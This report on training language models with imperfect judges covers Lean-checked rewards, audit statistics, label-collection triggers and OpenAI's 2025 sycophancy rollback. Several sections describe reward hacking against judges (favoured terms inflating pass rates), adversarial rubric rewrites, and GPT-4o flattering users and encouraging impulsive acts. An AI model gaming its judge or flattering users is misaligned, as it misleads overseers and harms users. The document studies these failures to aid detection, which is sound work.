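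1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask a labeler to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace a demonstration when the labeler prefers the new answer, up to a limit (15 percent of the dataset per round in most experiments).
5. Train a new model from the beginning on the revised dataset, and repeat.

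For example, suppose 60 percent of the demonstrations and 70 percent of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. When only one of the two is correct, the labeler picks it 65 percent of the time. Only the new answer is correct in 28 percent of pairs, and only the demonstration is correct in 18 percent. With no limit on replacements, the labeler fixes about 18 percent of the demonstrations (0.28 × 0.65) and spoils about 6 percent (0.18 × 0.35). The share of correct demonstrations rises from 60 to about 72 percent, even though the labeler is often wrong.

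Ye and colleagues first used small models as the unreliable labelers for larger ones, on math, database queries and safe instruction following. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these labels brought little or no improvement over training on the demonstrations alone, while refining the data helped in all four settings. Under DPO, the policy learned the labelers' mistakes when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, and couldn't unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations when the penalty was strong.

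The researchers then recruited people and gave them one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One person who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature, and a labeler replaced this with a model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement again did better than DPO, according to GPT-4o.

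These tasks were within the workers' competence, and the results most resembled those from the simulations with reliable comparisons. The study therefore provides little evidence about answers that labelers can't assess. If labelers consistently prefer convincing mistakes, refinement will put those mistakes into the training data. DPO also has no separate reward model, so Ye and colleagues did not test whether the same comparisons would have been more useful for refitting one. They did find that replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable judgments helped.

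### Rewards that depend on a proof

In a formal proof, every step follows fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. Mathematicians often write such proofs in a language called Lean.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train policies on math problems without an answer key. The policy answers each problem eight times. An automated system translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the attempts with that answer earn a reward. If it doesn't, the method slightly penalizes the most common answer and shifts reward toward the more popular of the other answers.

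The method worked about as well as training on the answer key. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, which also cover programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

| Policy | Language-model judge | Lean check | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.0% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.6% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Rewarding a policy's own most common answer was a dangerous fallback, even alongside a formal check. When the researchers did this after failed proofs, both Qwen policies' scores on the AIME problems fell to zero.

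The Lean system also made mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct according to the key, versus 75.9 percent for the language-model judge. But it accepted 88 percent of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the system's errors to steps before the proof check, such as translating the problem into Lean.

For example, suppose the problem is to find the smallest positive whole number whose square is divisible by 12, which is 6. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so translating "positive whole number" as "natural number" changes the answer to 0, because 0 squared is divisible by 12. A proof of that answer would be valid, so the policy would be rewarded for getting the original problem wrong. Someone who understands both the problem and Lean could catch the error by reading one line.

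### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

In research mathematics, very few people may be able to assess an answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. A well-written proof might still contain a gap that only a few specialists would notice.

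In August 2026, OpenAI's next large release presented ten results by Astra, then an unreleased model, along with formal proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and the Lean files, and that the files contained no uses of "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Lean.

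If the Lean files pass the checker, the formal theorems follow from the definitions and axioms the files use, so specialists can trust those theorems without searching the manuscript for a gap. Specialists still have to confirm that each formal theorem expresses the problem mathematicians were trying to solve, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. This usually means reading the definitions and the theorem statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

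That check is especially important when the same model finds a result, helps write it up, and formalizes it. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account, in which Astra found the results, people used it to write them up, and it then translated each argument into Lean. If Astra had misunderstood a problem, the same misunderstanding could appear in both the write-up and the Lean proof. The formal check also doesn't establish that the write-up matches the Lean proof, or that the result is new and important.

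Most of what a policy writes can't be checked formally. A computer could verify the arithmetic in the memo about the German plant, but not whether closing the plant in March is wise. A developer can use formal checks to save experts' time for such questions, but a policy that writes correct proofs may still give bad business advice.

### Judges that change with the policy

The ladder that Yang and colleagues use to classify training methods has five levels:

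| Level | Main source of feedback and tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People supply a label or answer for each training item | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| L1 | A reusable judge applies human preferences or criteria | A reward model or a rubric |
| L2 | Rewards come from other evidence, such as agreement or a proof | The Lean check |
| L3 | Models also generate or select their own tasks | A model that sets itself new problems |
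| L4 | The policy, rewards and tasks all develop together | An idealized system; people set goals and audit it |

At a higher level, people do less during training, but the feedback is not necessarily more reliable. One system can use several levels. Ordinary RLHF is at L0 when people compare answers and at L1 when a reward model applies their preferences to new answers.

Self-trained judges fall between L1 and L2. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method Yang and colleagues describe, the same model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on pairs of the best and worst. Self-Taught Evaluators, another method they describe, produces deliberately inferior answers and trains the judge on its own reasoning when it identifies them correctly. These methods can make a judge better at recognizing differences the model already understands. But judges are more likely to approve a wrong answer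 they wrote themselves, so self-training can reinforce a model's errors.

People can break this cycle with relatively few labels. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy that explains its decisions, using a judge that scored the explanations against the video. The judge began as Claude Opus 5 with a written rubric, and the researchers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its scores. When the policy stopped improving, experts scored a selection of its recent answers. An AI agent revised the rubric to fit the experts' scores and brought the remaining disagreements back to them. This combines two forms of re-anchoring: rewriting the judge's instructions and then retraining the small judge.

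After the first round, the small judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on mostly ordinary driving scenes, but at only 0.07 on the difficult scenes that the researchers selected later. Calibrating the judge with 179 difficult scenes raised the correlation to 0.74 on a separate test set. The difficult scenes include the failures the policy still had to learn from, though they don't represent its answers as a whole.

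The policies improved too. The starting model scored 60.6 out of 100 for its reasoning. With the same training budget, it reached 67.3 when trained with the first version of the judge and 71.6 when trained with the third. The choice of training examples also changed between rounds, so the better judge may not explain the whole difference. The scores came from a separate judge that the same team had built on human-written reference explanations.

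Zhou and colleagues let experts change their scores after reading the agent's explanations, which may have corrected some mistakes but may also have drawn the experts toward the judge's view. The researchers kept the test labels fixed to guard against this. Because the experts could watch the video and see, for example, that the policy had overlooked a pedestrian, the study doesn't test answers that experts can't assess.

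## Signals for collecting fresh human labels

Zhou and colleagues asked their experts for new scores when the driving policy stopped improving. This was their trigger, the measurable sign that starts a new round of human labeling. The policies improved over the rounds, but the researchers did not compare this trigger with any other. On many tasks, a developer has to pay for human labels to find out whether a policy has stopped improving. Other signals are cheaper or come earlier.

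### Eight possible triggers

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured how well a signal finds or limits a judge's mistakes on existing data. Using the signal to start new rounds of labeling while a policy trains is harder.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Any problem that labelers notice | Problems that grow between rounds | Used in practice; support comes from developers' reports |
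| Distance from the last labeled policy | Large changes in the policy's answers | Whether the changes are good or bad | Proposed, with indirect support |
| Judge uncertainty | Answers the judge finds difficult | Confident mistakes | Tested |
| Disagreement between judges | Mistakes that only some judges make | Mistakes that the judges share | Tested |
| Rising reward with flat audited quality | Judge hacking | Mistakes that the auditors also miss | Proposed; the pattern has appeared in experiments |
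| Failed replacement test | A judge that does worse than a human labeler | Mistakes that the judge and the labelers share | Test validated; use as a trigger only proposed |
| New domain | Work on which nobody has checked the judge | Changes within a familiar domain | Proposed, with indirect support |
| Revised principles | Labels and reward models that follow the old principles | Changes in people's values before any revision | Proposed, with indirect support |

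### Schedules, new domains and new principles

The oldest trigger for collecting fresh labels is a regular schedule. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers reported updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert describes a typical small contract in which a data vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. The first batches mainly help the vendor and the model team agree on what good labels look like, and the team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

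Collecting labels on a schedule can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, because people read new answers whether or not anything seems wrong. But the labels may come too late. In one of Wang's experiments, a judge got halfway to accepting every wrong answer in about 26 training steps. It therefore makes more sense to schedule labeling by the number of training steps or graded answers than by weeks.

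Vendors also limit how quickly a developer can respond to any other trigger. According to Lambert, buyers have to reserve labelers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead and can't simply postpone the work. A developer who finds a problem during training may have to pause the run unless it already has a few qualified people available.

A new domain is easier to plan for, because the developer usually chooses to enter it. Omar and colleagues found that whether a judge could replace a human labeler depended more on the dataset than on the judge. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was overconfident about programming answers until its developers recalibrated it with 100 labeled ones. Deciding what counts as new is difficult. Zhou and colleagues' small judge followed human scores well on ordinary driving scenes but hardly at all on difficult ones, although a developer would probably put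 both in the same domain.

When a developer revises the principles, the old labels reflect an outdated standard. A reward model fitted to them will go on applying that standard, as Anthropic's older one probably did when it rewarded evasive refusals. A judge prompted with the principles can use the new version immediately, but the changes may not have the intended effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, four successive rewrites of a code judge's rubric left its agreement with the reference scores between 43 and 46 percent. Agreement rose to 52 percent only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric.

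Rewriting a judge's rubric can also make the judge less accurate on data the developer isn't checking. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such rewrites. They found some that preserved a judge's accuracy on a benchmark but reduced it on other data by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and 27.9 percent for harmlessness. After revising a rubric, a developer should therefore collect some human labels in every domain where the judge will work.

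### How far the policy has moved

A developer needs no new labels to measure how much the policy has changed since people last labeled its answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier to compare people's choices with a judge's probabilities. Here it compares how often the policy writes each answer now with how often it did then.

A large distance means the old labels mostly cover answers the policy now rarely generates, so reweighting them, as Xia and colleagues do, may no longer work.

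But distance doesn't show whether the policy has improved. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts every convincing wrong answer, the share of correct answers rises from 30 to 95 percent in the first three rounds of training, while the policy moves a distance of 1.15. Over the next 27 rounds, the share falls to 56 percent, but the policy moves only 0.72. A developer who collected labels each time the policy had moved more than 1 since the last collection would do so by the second round, while the policy was improving, and then not again before the thirtieth.

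Harmless changes can also produce a large distance. For example, a policy that starts every answer with a greeting is far from one that never does. Distance is useful for deciding when to look at the policy's answers, but it is a poor reason to refit the judge.

### Judge uncertainty and a guaranteed agreement rate

A judge's uncertainty can identify individual answers that need a closer look. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use it to guarantee how often a judge agrees with people. The developer chooses a target, such as 85 percent agreement, and the judge labels only the pairs on which it is confident enough to meet that target. The procedure has four steps:

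1. Estimate the judge's confidence. The judge compares the same two answers several times, usually five, with different example comparisons in each prompt to simulate different human labelers. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.82.
2. Collect human labels on a random sample of pairs. The main experiments used 500.
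3. Set a confidence threshold. Start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each level, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. Stop before this limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.
4. Abstain below the threshold. A stronger judge with its own threshold then tries the pair. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the pair gets no label.

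Suppose the developer tolerates 15 percent disagreement. At one threshold, the judge is confident about 200 of the human-labeled pairs and disagrees with people on 22 of them, or 11 percent. The upper limit, set so that it has only a 10 percent chance of being too low, is about 14.4 percent, so this threshold is acceptable. At the next one, the judge is confident about 250 pairs and disagrees on 35, or 14 percent. The limit is now about 17.2 percent, so the developer keeps the previous threshold. The guarantee is:

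P(judge agrees with people, given that it labels the pair) ≥ 0.85

It holds with a probability of at least 90 percent, because the 500 pairs might by chance be unusually easy for the judge.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena with three judges of increasing strength: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78 percent of all pairs. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the three judges together labeled 63 percent of the pairs and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random trials.

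The margin for error was essential. When the researchers accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its stated probability was at least 85 percent, they met the target in 0.1 percent of trials. When they used the human labels to set GPT-4's threshold but left out the margin, they met the target in 54 percent.

Jung and colleagues left the other 37 percent of pairs unlabeled. A developer could send these pairs to people, but people disagree on some of them too. In a separate sample, three to five people labeled each pair. On average, 90 percent of them chose the majority label on pairs the judges labeled, compared with 82 percent on pairs the judges left out. A judge's uncertainty can therefore come from questions that are hard for the judge or from questions on which people disagree.

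### When the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes that the human-labeled pairs and the new pairs come from the same source. Training breaks this assumption because it changes the policy's answers. Suppose that at first 95 percent of the pairs above the threshold are ordinary, and people agree with the judge on 90 percent of those. The other 5 percent contain a convincing mistake, and people agree with the judge on only 10 percent of them. Overall agreement is:

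0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge meets its 85 percent target. Training against it then makes convincing mistakes more common, until 30 percent of the confident pairs contain one:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The judge is as confident about convincing mistakes as about ordinary pairs, so it doesn't abstain more often as these mistakes become more common. If people review only the verdicts the judge is unsure about, they won't see these mistakes. New human labels on the current policy's answers would restore the guarantee, but a developer who watches only the judge's uncertainty will have no reason to collect them.

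The guarantee can hold under milder changes. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The judges still met the 85 percent target in 91 percent of trials, although they labeled only 55 percent of the pairs. None of those chatbots had been trained against the judges, so the experiment doesn't test a policy that has learned the judges' weaknesses.

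### How many labels an audit needs

To find confident mistakes, a developer has to audit a random sample that includes confident verdicts. The number of labels depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the judge used to agree with people on 80 percent of pairs. The developer will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. If p₀ is the old agreement rate and p₁ the new one, the approximate number of pairs is:

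n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

| Agreement falls from 80% to | Labeled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | 418 |
| 77% | about 1,140 |

With 109 pairs, the developer should suspect a problem if agreement in the sample is below about 74 percent. At one to ten dollars a label, this audit costs roughly $100 to $1,100, while the audit needed to detect a three-point fall costs ten times as much. Frequent small audits can catch a serious failure, but they will usually miss a gradual decline until it is large.

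The calculation treats the original 80 percent as exact. If that figure comes from a sample the same size as the new one, detecting a fall to 70 percent takes about 231 pairs in each sample. A developer who audits an unchanged judge 20 times has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so it is sensible to confirm an alarm with a second sample before refitting the judge.

Agreement can also fall even if the judge hasn't got worse. As a policy improves, its two answers to a prompt may become closer in quality, and people will then disagree more with each other too. AltRA-Test, the replacement test described earlier, accounts for this by comparing the judge with people on the same answers.

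Agreement can also stay the same while judge bias changes, so the audit should count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. The developer can then compare the judge's reward with human ratings of quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adding a judge's favored terms to every answer raised an AI agent's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent without making the agent any more precise at finding defects. A rising pass rate is therefore a good reason to run an audit early, although the policy may really be improving.

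### Why approved answers need more checking

Training makes the answers a judge approves more common, so wrongly approved answers can spread. These answers can also look good to the developer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional names. A human expert gave it 1 because the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The same judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained real login credentials and silently discarded errors. It described this error handling as defensive programming.

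Suppose a judge approves 30 percent of a policy's answers, and the share of these approvals that are wrong rises from 10 to 20 percent. By the same formula, a developer needs human labels for about 69 approved answers to detect the rise. A random sample of all the policy's answers would need about 230 to include that many approved ones, so sampling directly from the approved answers saves more than two-thirds of the labels. With a reward model, which gives scores instead of approvals, the developer can oversample the highest-scoring answers.

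The audit should still include some rejected answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, wrongly rejecting just twelve correct answers taught a policy to refuse a whole category of questions it could have answered.

Oversampling also requires a correction when the developer estimates the judge's overall accuracy. If auditors find that 80 percent of the approvals and 95 percent of the rejections are right, and the judge approves 30 percent of all answers, its accuracy is:

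0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.905

A simple average over an audit with equal numbers of approved and rejected answers would give 87.5 percent, which is too low.

### A judge tuned on 15 examples

The labels used to improve a judge can't also be used to audit it fairly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for example, a code judge's agreement fell from 80 percent on the 15 directories used to tune it to 51.9 percent on the full set of 54, though the size of that drop should be interpreted with caution.

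Chance could explain part of this fall. A match rate of 80 percent on 15 directories is 12 matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 96 percent. Tuning on the same examples also inflates the match rate, because the developer keeps whichever instructions happen to suit those examples.

The reference scores also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the original 15 directories, but a model scored the other 39. Its developers had tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Some of these mismatches may be the scoring model's mistakes rather than the judge's. The case is a good warning against trusting a small tuning set, but weak evidence of how far the judge's agreement with people fell.

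A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some human labels before tuning begins. If anyone uses those labels to revise the judge, the next audit needs new ones.

### Choosing items for people to label

An audit needs a partly random sample, but the labels for refitting a judge can come from the answers where it is most likely to be wrong. Disagreement between judges is one way to find those answers. This works only when the judges make different mistakes. Different models often make the same mistakes, as the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* seem to have done.

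Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for conflicts between a labeling model and a reward model. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then sort the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer than the other one. A large lead means the label fits the general pattern in the data. If the lead is small or negative, the reward model fits the label poorly even after training on it, and GPT-4o's mistakes are most common among these pairs.

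The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative leads and sends those with the next most negative leads to people. It then trains a new reward model on GPT-4o's most reliable labels and the human labels, which are usually duplicated several times to give them more influence. The researchers repeat this process for several rounds.

On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6 percent when people labeled 6 percent of the data. On summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with 7 percent of the human labels. Random selection gained only about a sixteenth as much per label on HH-RLHF and a fifth as much on summaries. Both of the higher accuracies are well above the 76 and 79 percent that Lee and colleagues' reward models reached with human labels on similar tasks, so the test pairs may have been easier or their labels cleaner.

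Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the final labels. On HH-RLHF, the policy beat the starting model 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for a policy trained on human labels alone and 52.5 percent for one whose human-labeled pairs were chosen at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the policy's answers.

This method can miss systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference and confidently agree with GPT-4o's labels. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels with large leads, amounting to less than 0.1 percent of the data. If people often disagree with those labels, the developer should revise GPT-4o's instructions. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the sample would contain fewer than 100, which is enough to find a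 major problem but not a modest bias.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to find a reward model's weak spots and then has AI models do most of the additional labeling. People label a "gold" set of pairs, and AI models label a "silver" set. Each of eight rounds works as follows:

1. Train the reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar unverified pairs. The method retrieves up to eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, and fewer if it was confidently right. If it gave the right answer a probability of 70 percent, for example, the method retrieves up to three.
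3. Have several AI models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. Add the new human and AI labels to the two sets.

In a test of the first round, selecting pairs with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human labels raised it by 2.3. Human examples in the prompt made the AI labels more useful, adding 0.9 points. A developer who can afford few human labels can therefore get some extra value from them by including them in the judge's prompt.

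The gain from human labels also depended on how people worked. In a separate comparison, human labels raised the score by 0.4 points when labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, and remained responsible for the final choice. If a trigger leads to labeling by hurried people without these resources, the new labels may help little.

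Both methods selected from existing datasets, so neither collected new human judgments on a current policy's answers. A developer could adapt them to select from those answers, but the reported savings might not hold for a policy that has learned to exploit the judge.

Labelers may also disagree. If careful people split 60 to 40 over the answers to the grieving man, the developer can collect more labels to measure the split more precisely, but they won't settle it. Extra labels are worthwhile only if the developer doesn't yet know how large the split is or which groups it divides.

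### When OpenAI overrode its testers

A trigger is useful only if the developer acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

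The model did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers' unease was the main warning available. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users.

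The rollout ended on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable and changed its instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The added reward came from fresh user feedback, so the problem was not a frozen AI judge falling behind its policy. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, which can differ from whether the answer was good for them. The experts had less data but examined the model's behavior more carefully. Their doubts did not prove that the model was sycophantic, but they justified a closer look before release.

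OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. Developers can make such a commitment easier to keep by deciding in advance what happens when testers are uneasy. For example, they could delay the release until humans have audited answers to users who are angry, mistaken or about to make a risky decision.
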